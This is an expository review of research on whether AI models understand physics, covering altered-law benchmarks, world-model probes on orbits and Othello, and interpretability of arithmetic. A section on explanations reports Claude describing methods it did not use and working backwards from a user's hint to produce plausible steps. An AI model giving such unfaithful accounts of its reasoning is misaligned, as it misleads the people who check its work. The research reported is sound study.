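A solver who slips back to real physics may not understand the new rule, or may understand it but have a much stronger habit get in the way, which psychologists call interference. People asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue are slow and sometimes say "red", though they know both colours. Similarly, Luchins's practised participants missed an easy way to measure 25 quarts, though they could subtract 3 from 28.

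In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by changing arithmetic in nine ways, such as making the plus sign mean multiplication, so that 123 + 10 = 1,230. They gave models either the rule or only examples. About a fifth of the questions had the same answer as in ordinary arithmetic, so a model that ignored the change would score about 20%.

Researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B eight examples of problems in which familiar operators had swapped meanings, and it then solved 29% of new ones. When they replaced the operators with letters, as in "5 A 4", it solved 96%. With 512 examples, it solved 45% of the problems with swapped operators and nearly 100% of those with letters. The model easily learned what a meaningless symbol stood for but had trouble learning a new meaning for a familiar one, which is good evidence of interference, at least in arithmetic.

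Stronger models' scores fell less. GPT-5 solved 84% of the problems across all nine changes when it had the rule and no examples, and 88% when it had 512 examples and no rule. O'Brien and colleagues had no human scores either, partly because few people would read 512 arithmetic examples. The physics equivalent of their control would be a world whose laws are unlike any in a textbook.

Interference only partly excuses a solver's mistake, because conceptual understanding includes recognizing when a method does not apply. A model that knows the physics may be different but still calculates with an energy that nobody mentioned has failed to recognize this. Whether interference caused the mistake still matters, because a solver whose only problem is interference should usually find the mistake on checking. When Mason and Singh asked some of their physics professors to reconsider problems they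 had put under the wrong principle, the professors corrected themselves. The models in Zhang's study mostly did not, though they had to check their work without the observations.

### Finding the law by experiment

Zhang's models received a fixed list of observations, but in two related studies, models chose their own experiments. One is NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics and mainly checks whether the model recovers the exact equation. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example in which gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4, so a model can tell that the familiar law is wrong by measuring the force at two distances.

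In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that leading models scored about 30% on NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that the models' performance halved when the measurements contained slight errors. Their own test has 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, and some of these worlds include invisible particles or extra dimensions. The model places particles, observes how they move, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new motions. It passes only if both are good enough.

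Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds within five attempts and 26% on a single attempt, while GPT-5.5 passed 36% and 22%. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the eleven models tested, but its explanations improved little after the first four rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it instead of rethinking the law. A formula can therefore predict well even when the idea behind it is wrong, much as a student can get the right number from a template. An AI judge from the Claude family scored the explanations, but it rated GPT-5.5's higher than Claude's when both had only a few rounds, so it did not consistently favour its own family.

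*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same task under a real law and under an altered version of it. With four observations per task, the nine models recovered an average of 59% of classic scientific laws and none of their altered versions. For laws from papers published between April and September 2026, chosen to be too recent for the models' training data, the averages were 21% and 9%. Altered versions of famous laws were harder to find than altered versions of recent ones, as would be expected if knowledge of the real law interferes with finding the altered one.

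Four observations are rarely enough to determine an exact formula. A model that has memorized the real law only has to confirm it, while a model given an altered law has to choose among many formulas that fit the data, as a physicist would. Even when the models could gather more observations by running their own experiments, the best one found only 1.7% of the altered classical laws.

In these studies, models are typically told from the start that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave no such hint. They put twelve models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where the models could push objects and build instruments. Fourteen rooms each had one altered law, and one room followed ordinary physics. A discovery counted only if the model stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments.

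GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none. In one room, a force drove a red ball north, and any push or throw briefly paused the force. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving later than expected, postponed the collision test it had planned, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar delay and carried on with its plan.

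When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Not looking for an altered law therefore explains some of its failures, but most remained even when it knew to look. The models also sometimes claimed altered laws that did not exist. In the ordinary room, an AI judge rejected 36% of their reports either for this reason or for giving an explanation that their experiments did not support.

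## What a model trained on planetary orbits learned

When researchers test a large language model on an invented physical law, they can't know everything it was trained on, so it is hard to tell which previously learned patterns interfere with its answers. They can avoid this problem by training a smaller model only on data they generate from laws they choose. They can then test whether a model that predicts the data well has a *world model*, an internal representation of a domain's state and rules from which predictions follow.

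Planetary motion suits this test because astronomers could predict the planets accurately before anyone could explain what moved them.

### The shape of an orbit and the force behind it

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet orbits in an ellipse with the sun at one focus and moves faster when it is closer to the sun. An astronomer who knows enough of a planet's past positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict where the planet will be next.

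Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses. The sun pulls on a planet with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this formula and Newton's second law. The formula also applies to situations that Kepler's laws do not cover.

Suppose a planet is moving in a circle and its sun suddenly loses half its mass. The sun's pull halves, and the planet is now moving at exactly escape speed, so it leaves on an open curve and never returns. Someone using the law of gravity would predict this, but someone who had only fitted a curve to the planet's past positions would expect it to keep circling. As long as the sun's mass stays the same, both methods predict the same positions.

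### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. The network had 109 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Its input was the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months, without any masses, speeds or forces.

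The network predicted positions the way a language model predicts text, by learning to predict the next *token*, the equivalent of a word. The researchers divided each axis of a map into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The map was 100 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin covered about two million kilometres.

The model's predictions for solar systems not in its training data had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When predicting a hundred steps ahead, the model had a squared error about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet had stayed still.

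That accuracy doesn't show which method the network used. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in the training data was an exact ellipse, and a network could predict all of them without representing any force.

### The inductive bias probe

Two learners can agree on everything they were taught and still answer a new question differently. Their answers depend on their *inductive bias*, the kind of rule they tend to choose when several fit the data. For example, someone who knows Newton's law needs to measure the force at only one point of an orbit to calculate it at every other point.

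Vafa and colleagues used this idea to build a test, the inductive bias probe:

1. Choose a world model and work out the true state for each input. For a planet and its sun, the state is their relative position, their relative velocity and their masses.
2. Make a small dataset in which the outputs depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it a little further.
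4. Record the copy's answers for inputs that were not in the dataset.
5. Repeat with many datasets, and check whether inputs with the same state get the same answers.

The simplest version of the test uses a marker that starts at position 1 on a line. Each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it where it is. One example uses three sequences on a line with three positions.

| Sequence | Moves | Final position |
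|---|---|---|
| A | right, left, right | 2 |
| B | right, stay | 2 |
| C | right, right | 3 |

Each small dataset assigns a 0 or a 1 to every position at random. A network that keeps track of the position always gives A and B the same answer. It gives A and C different answers in about half of the datasets, because two random labels differ half the time.

The bias towards *respecting state* (R-IB) measures how often inputs with the same state get the same answer. The bias towards *distinguishing state* (D-IB) measures how often inputs with different states get different answers. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

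If the network gives A and B the same answer in eight of ten datasets, R-IB is 0.6, because guessing would produce about five matches and eight is three-fifths of the way from five to ten. If it gives A and C different answers in three of the ten, D-IB is also 0.6, because the ideal is five. The test needs both measures because a network that always answered 1 would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. A network that used only the last move would group A with C, much as a novice groups two physics problems because both contain a ramp.

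On a line with five positions, the transformer's R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB was 0.68, although every move it predicted was legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher on shorter lines.

The researchers made 100 datasets whose outputs were simple functions of an orbit's true state. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

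### Asking the network for the force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict force directly. They used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor.

This is strong evidence because the task is easy for anyone who knows the law. The force always points towards the sun, and the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, so the answer depends only on the planet's position. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well.

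In a larger test, the network predicted the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. The researchers then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of these predictions. They got five different formulas, including these three.

| Source of the predictions | Formula found |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| Network, sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
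| Network, sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The search found Newton's law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, though, and when the predictions are inaccurate, the formula may mostly describe their errors. The result shows that the network did not apply Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that the network had five laws of its own.

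The network also lacked information that the oracle had. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but when its sun barely moves, that mass has no effect on the orbit and can't be inferred from a list of positions. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the network two known forces from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. That network's formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, though its force at least weakens with distance.

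### Othello

Researchers had earlier found what looked like a world model in networks trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. A network trained on game transcripts is given only the list of squares played. To predict legal moves, it must track the discs or find some substitute.

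According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), previous studies of one such network, Othello-GPT, found that it updates an internal representation of the board and uses it to predict legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

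Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on 20 million games. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB was 0.62. A transformer that had not been trained on any games before the probe had an R-IB of 0.71 and a D-IB of 0.84. For the four other types of network, training on the games raised R-IB and lowered D-IB.

The networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves they allow. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network can predict those moves without distinguishing between the boards. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

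The probe may understate what the networks learned. It counts two boards that differ by a single disc as different states, so a network that sensibly treats similar boards alike scores lower on D-IB. Training on the games also helped a lot with new questions about the board. The transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training.

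So a network can represent enough of the board to choose legal moves without using that representation for every new task. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) describes understanding as a matter of degree and calls this kind "fractured". On Freeborn's account, a network can capture real regularities, but its competence often consists of pieces that are each reliable in a limited area rather than a few general principles.

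### The same question for language models

The orbit network's training data contained no physics text, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models whose training data did: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the other 440. They told the model that the planet orbited a sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

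A physicist who guessed that the outcomes were forces could predict the last one from a single known value. In the published example, the planet is 27.0 astronomical units from the sun when the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, and 25.6 units away at the last position. Newton's law gives a final outcome of 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0/25.6)², or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) lists the formulas that symbolic regression found for them. Each formula contains one of the two masses but not the distance.

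This test is weaker evidence about language models than the main experiment is about the orbit network. It covered only five solar systems, and a single mass can be enough to tell five systems apart. In the published example, distance changed the force by only about a tenth over the whole sequence, so a formula could leave out distance and still fit fairly well. The models could also have done well without the law by drawing a smooth curve through the ten known values. Their failure may reflect trouble producing hundreds of numbers as much as ignorance of gravity.

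### Why the network failed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued that much of the failure came from how the original researchers had represented positions. Each position bin starts as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that, for example, bin 3,412 is next to bin 3,413.

Liu and colleagues examined the orbit network, which Vafa's group had released. They looked for a weighted sum of each bin's numbers that would give its true coordinate, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. When they used it to plot a circular orbit, the points formed a fuzzy cloud instead of a circle. A network that can't compute distance accurately will have trouble applying a law that depends on it.

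In smaller experiments with a point moving back and forth, they measured how this map of positions improves with training:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall from a perfect map about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. The formula describes small networks, and the improvement slowed with much more data.

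The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have recovered much of the information that this measurement missed. A poor map at the input therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The network can instead take the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's group had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues had the same problem at first, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed it by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect ones. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers then worked better than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

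### Two positions or a hundred

Even with this change, the network did not learn mainly about forces. What it learned depended on its *context*, the number of past positions it could use.

Newton's method needs only two. If a planet is at position r now and was at position p one step earlier, its next position is approximately

2r − p + aΔt²

where Δt is the length of a step and a is the acceleration that gravity causes. Without gravity, the planet would simply repeat its last movement, which gives 2r − p.

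Suppose a planet moves around the sun in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, in units where G times the sun's mass is also 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). Repeating the last movement would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity accelerates it towards the sun at a rate of 1, which shifts that position inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

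Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts on simulated ellipses. They then looked inside the networks for the force and for the parameters that fix an ellipse's size, shape and direction. To do this they used *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, fitted to predict some quantity.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
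| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They describe the short-context network as Newtonian and the long-context one as Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better far into the future. An ellipse fitted to a hundred positions averages out small errors, while a step-by-step calculation carries each error into the next step.

The network that represented the force more precisely made the less accurate predictions. Accuracy on familiar cases therefore can't show which method a network uses, and it may even favour the template. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data. One test would be a planet whose sun suddenly lost mass, provided that the tester told the network about the change.

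The Keplerian network learned nothing false, since every planet in its data followed an ellipse that a few parameters described completely. The researchers limited the context to two positions because they already knew that Newton's second law needs only two. Their result shows that a general-purpose network can come to represent force when its design favors doing so, but not that the network would have found the right design.

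Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, also found that accurate prediction and knowledge of the force do not always occur together. They trained networks almost identical in size to the original, with the same 7,000 bins but far less data, then fine-tuned them on a few known forces. They scored each predicted direction by the cosine of its angle to the true direction, which is 1 when the two match and 0 when they are perpendicular.

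The plain network's force scores averaged 0.34, which corresponds to an error of about 70 degrees. The best of the nine versions on this measure averaged 0.54, or about 57 degrees. It worked with positions relative to the star and had extra training on how each body's representation changes over time. A different version predicted positions most accurately. Each version was trained only once for the force scores, so their exact order might change if the training were repeated.

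### What a linear probe can miss

The reply by Liu and colleagues depends on linear probes, which have known weaknesses.

A probe may be able to recover a quantity from any sufficiently large network, even if the network didn't learn that quantity in training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, gave an untrained network with random parameters a scrambled version of two hidden numbers. A linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly from a layer only about 100 units wide.

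This matters for the orbits because every sun in Liu's simulations had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. Liu and colleagues don't report how well a probe would do on an untrained network. Still, random features can't easily explain why networks with different contexts gave such different results.

A probe also can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. To test that, a researcher has to change the internal representation of the force and see whether the predicted position changes as Newton's law requires. A study summarised by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, set out four criteria for claims about what a network computes, two of them causal. It found that a transformer trained on oscillating systems used the matrix exponential,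 a standard tool for calculating how such systems change over time.

Finally, a network can represent the current state correctly and still predict the next one wrongly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They gave a controller the exact state of the cart and pole but added errors to its model of their motion. The probes still scored a perfect 1, while the controller got worse and worse at balancing the pole.

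They also found the reverse problem in trained agents. Some did well on simple control tasks although their internal predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one agent trained specifically for the task and made it plan with its internal predictions alone, its scores on two of the tasks dropped sharply.

### From small networks to large language models

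Some accounts of the orbit experiment apply its result to AI in general. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* suggests that a result like this would be strong evidence that current AI models can't understand the world. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the same study under a title about language models, although the study's main experiments used networks trained only on orbits, moves along a line or Othello games.

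Large language models have far more parameters than the orbit network, and their training text includes Newton's law along with thousands of problems that apply it. They don't have to discover the law from positions, so the orbit network's failure to do so is weak evidence about them. The success of Liu's small networks is equally weak evidence that a language model represents forces when it answers a question about a planet.

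The experiment refutes a general argument people sometimes make for large models, that a system can't predict data this well without having learned the process that produced them. The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly but could not work out the force on the Earth.

Vafa and colleagues could not run their full probe on the language models, because the models' owners don't release the parameters and repeating the test over many datasets would have cost too much. Researchers could run it on a language model with public parameters, but only in a domain where they know the true state of every input. The true state is easy to know for a planet or a board game, but much harder for most of the subjects that people ask language models about.

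## Whether people and models err for the same reasons

Critics who say that a model only matches patterns usually assume that people reason from principles instead. Many of the studies behind this criticism never asked people the same questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested people and models on the same questions.

### Everyday questions altered by a word

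Studdiford and Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. They gave the questions to 142 people recruited online and to 46 language models.

In one question, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and people and models have to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both did well. When the soup was on the table instead, the expected answer was "colder", but both often still chose "warmer". People did well again when they were told that the soup got colder and had to say where it was. Someone reasoning from a mental model of a kitchen, in which a stove heats only what is on it, should get all three versions right.

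In another question, a painting is north of Ali, who turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, because turning changes what is in front of a person but not where north is. People got 58% of such questions right for nearby objects and 64% for distant ones such as Chicago. Guessing would give 50%.

Changing a few words sometimes made a much larger difference. The table shows examples from the main questions and from a second set in which only the object varied.

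| Situation | Expected answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ali, behind a wagon, pushes on it | The wagon moves | 100% |
| Ali, in the wagon, pushes on it | The wagon doesn't move | 25% |
| Coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove | The coffee gets colder | 79% |
| Stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove | The stew gets colder | under 1% |

Only about twenty people answered each of the main questions, so the percentages for single questions are rough.

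On average, people got 71% of the main questions right, DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model that got only 61% right, matched people best. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 11 kinds, each in two forms, and compared people's average accuracy on these 22 groups with the model's. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. Simple measures of how common the wording was did not explain the match.

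The match was weaker for individual questions. In the second set, the correlation between people and Gemma-4-12B was 0.40, so the model's results accounted for about a sixth of the variation in people's results. Both did worse on the same broad kinds of question, but they often got different examples wrong.

Carelessness doesn't explain most of people's errors. When another group of participants answered some questions a second time, the odds of a wrong answer were nearly four times as high if their first answer had been wrong. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

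Some of these answers may not be errors, though. Soup on a table gets colder only if it is hotter than the room. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may also assume that this matters, as the children in Grenoble did with the sheep and goats. A stew near a lit stove is probably about to go on it, while a cup of coffee is probably there for someone to drink. Another question asks whether a bowling ball is close to Ali or far away after Ali throws it, and only about 10% of people chose the official answer, "close". Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, but ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the errors on the wagon and painting questions.

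### Disturbing parts of the models

Matching errors could come from different processes, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models. They examined *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, and sorted them by what they respond to:

1. Take a question, such as the one about the painting to the north.
2. Write three versions that change the relation and therefore the answer, for example with "South" for "North".
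3. Write three versions that change only the object, for example with "mountain" for "painting", so that the answer stays the same.
4. Run the model on the original question, but replace one head's output with the output it gave for an altered version, and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer shifts.

An attention head is sensitive to structure if changing the relation affects it more than changing the object does, and sensitive to content if the reverse is true. The models had both kinds. In Gemma-4-12B, the activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than that of the structure-sensitive heads.

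When the researchers then switched off even a few of the most content-sensitive heads, the match with people quickly weakened. Switching off structure-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off randomly chosen heads. This pattern held across the 15 models they examined this way. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

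The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second, but the method partly guarantees the first. Questions about Chicago and about a painting have the same structure, so only a part of the model that responds to content can make it answer them differently. The content-sensitive heads tended to come earlier in the models, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. Removing them also reduced the models' accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage. The researchers could not run the equivalent experiment on people, so their evidence for the claim about human reasoning is that people and models gave similar answers.

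The strongest models matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that stronger models still match patterns and have learned which abstractions suit a task. They did not examine the models' internals, however, and the results would look the same if the stronger models relied more on structure. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on questions that people found harder, even after the researchers controlled for question type. Questions that people find hard can therefore also be difficult for a model that usually answers them correctly.

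### How a model adds two numbers

Arithmetic makes it easier to compare methods, because the schoolbook procedure is known exactly. A person adding 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the same sum through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model ran two paths in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other worked out its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The part of the model that combined a 6 with a 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. In a list of citations, for example, it helped predict the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960.

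Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found more than two such partial methods in four other models, including Meta's Llama3-8B. Some of the model's neurons (single units in its network) became active only for particular patterns in the numbers. In one example, 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raised the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number.

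No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 145 to 165, and a third for answers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they see it as neither a stored table of answers nor a general algorithm.

They tested the idea by switching neurons off. On problems where a type of rule applied, removing all the neurons that followed it cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage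 of rules.

The method researchers find in a model depends partly on how they look for it. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves, and acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model. The models they studied also process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes column-by-column addition harder to learn. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a more unified method, in which three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation.

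Partial rules can also combine into a general tool. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converted 14 to February, rather than counting around a cycle of twelve as the researchers had expected. The same 28 neurons did the addition for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Different clusters of these neurons tracked the sum's remainder after division by different numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10.

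Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months. The model then answered "February", whatever the question had asked, about as reliably as it answered ordinary questions about months. They also copied in the other direction, from month questions the model had got wrong into sums. In 63% of these cases, the model had computed the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October) and gone wrong only in turning it into a month.

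Shortcuts fail in predictable places. A model that writes an answer from left to right has to choose the first digit before working out the rest. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that the models it tested checked only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry into the hundreds. But 7 + 5 carries 1, which turns the 9 into 10, so the answer starts with 4 instead of 3. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy can collapse on numbers longer than those it trained on, even when its internal representation of numbers improves.

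People use shortcuts too. Many adults would work out 36 + 59 in their heads as 36 + 60 − 1. But they can also use a written procedure that works for numbers of any length, while the models in these experiments had to answer at once, without written working. Current models can write out their steps or run a program, so the experiments tested their mental arithmetic rather than the limits of what they can calculate.

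### Explanations that do not match the method

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had found that 36 + 59 is 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but separately developed its own method of adding during training.

The same research gives three examples of Claude's written reasoning that vary in how accurately they describe its internal computation. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was finding the square root of 64, and its internal activity included that step. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user gave a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that would lead to the suggested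 answer. The method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so failing to find a step is weaker evidence than observing one.

People also describe their own methods badly. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones, but often judged 798 to be odd. Many of those who judged it correctly still said it was "less even" than 400. Similarly, Claude gave a correct rule for addition but had used a different one.

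In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Like Claude, they apparently gave the kind of reason people usually give.

The comparison is limited because the experiments on people concern quick judgements. Someone who adds on paper and reports carrying a 1 usually did carry it. A reader can also check a written solution without knowing how the solver reached it, although a valid derivation is weak evidence that the solver's actual method will work on the next problem.

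### Molecules with misleading hydrogen bonds

In *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models Is Shaped by Human Language*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) tested models on a technical task in which a familiar pattern usually works but sometimes misleads. A molecule can twist into many shapes, some more stable than others. A *hydrogen bond*, a weak attraction between a hydrogen atom and a nearby oxygen or nitrogen atom, usually makes a shape more stable. *Strain*, caused by twisting or bending the molecule's ordinary bonds, makes it less stable. A hydrogen bond is easy to spot from the positions of a few atoms, while strain can build up in small amounts throughout the molecule.

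The researchers gave 28 models the atomic coordinates of 30 shapes of each of 27 molecules and asked them to rank each molecule's shapes by stability. They took the correct order from quantum-mechanical calculations and scored only pairs of shapes with clearly different energies. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and −1 is completely reversed.

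GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61, while always choosing the shape with more hydrogen bonds scored 0.16. The best models were therefore doing more than counting hydrogen bonds, and they had also improved on pairs without hydrogen bonds. Models did badly when the researchers asked them to recall the energies of shapes from a public database, so memory is unlikely to explain the scores.

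In 805 pairs, one shape had more hydrogen bonds than the other. The shape with more bonds was more stable in 715 of them, and many recent models ranked these pairs almost perfectly. In the other 90, strain or other effects outweighed the extra hydrogen bonds, and nearly all the models failed. GPT-6 Astra was a partial exception, but it still scored −0.72, meaning it put roughly 86% of these pairs in the wrong order. Models that did better on the 715 pairs tended to do worse on the 90.

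Difficulty alone should produce scores near zero, as it did on these 90 pairs for one of the approximate physics programs that chemists use. The models scored far below zero, which means that something pushed them towards the wrong answer.

The models' explanations often mentioned the strain and described its geometry correctly, but misjudged how much energy it added. This resembles the error of a student who knows that a marble must reverse direction but doesn't see how large a force that takes. A separate analysis of the models' rankings, which did not depend on their written explanations, also found that most models gave strain little weight. GPT-6 Astra gave more weight than the others to strain from twisted bonds, which probably explains why it did less badly.

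Semakin and colleagues argue that models inherited this blind spot from human chemists, whose writing discusses hydrogen bonds far more than strain spread across a molecule. That is plausible, but no chemists ranked the shapes, so the study doesn't show that people make the same errors. Models might also favour hydrogen bonds because these are easier than strain to calculate from a list of coordinates. Training a model on texts that discuss strain more fully would help separate the two explanations.

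### What a shared error shows

Different processes can produce the same mistake. A child who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 writes 85. A model that gets the last digit right but estimates the total too low could also write 85. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that both forgot to carry, even though the model's method did not involve carrying.

Language models may also share people's errors because they learn from people's writing. If people tend to write about stew near stoves and cities to the north, a model can pick up the same expectations without processing them as a person does. A shared error may also come from an ambiguous question. Showing a shared mechanism would therefore take more than matching answers. Researchers could, for example, predict which small change would make both people and models fail, then test that prediction on new questions.

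Mancoridis and colleagues argued that a short exam designed for people works only on solvers that make the same kinds of mistakes as people, so shared errors matter for exams even without a shared mechanism. The correlation of 0.89 suggests that some models partly meet this condition for everyday reasoning. The lower correlation on single questions and the weaker match between people and the strongest models make the condition less safe to rely on.

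In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that one success is weaker evidence of other abilities in a language model than in a person. People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict how it will behave. That inference is less reliable for a model because many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. They compare the model to a jury that returns one verdict after its members work in relays and leave notes for one another, some expert and others careless. They accept that human brains also do many things at once, but think that people coordinate them well enough for the inference to work in practice.

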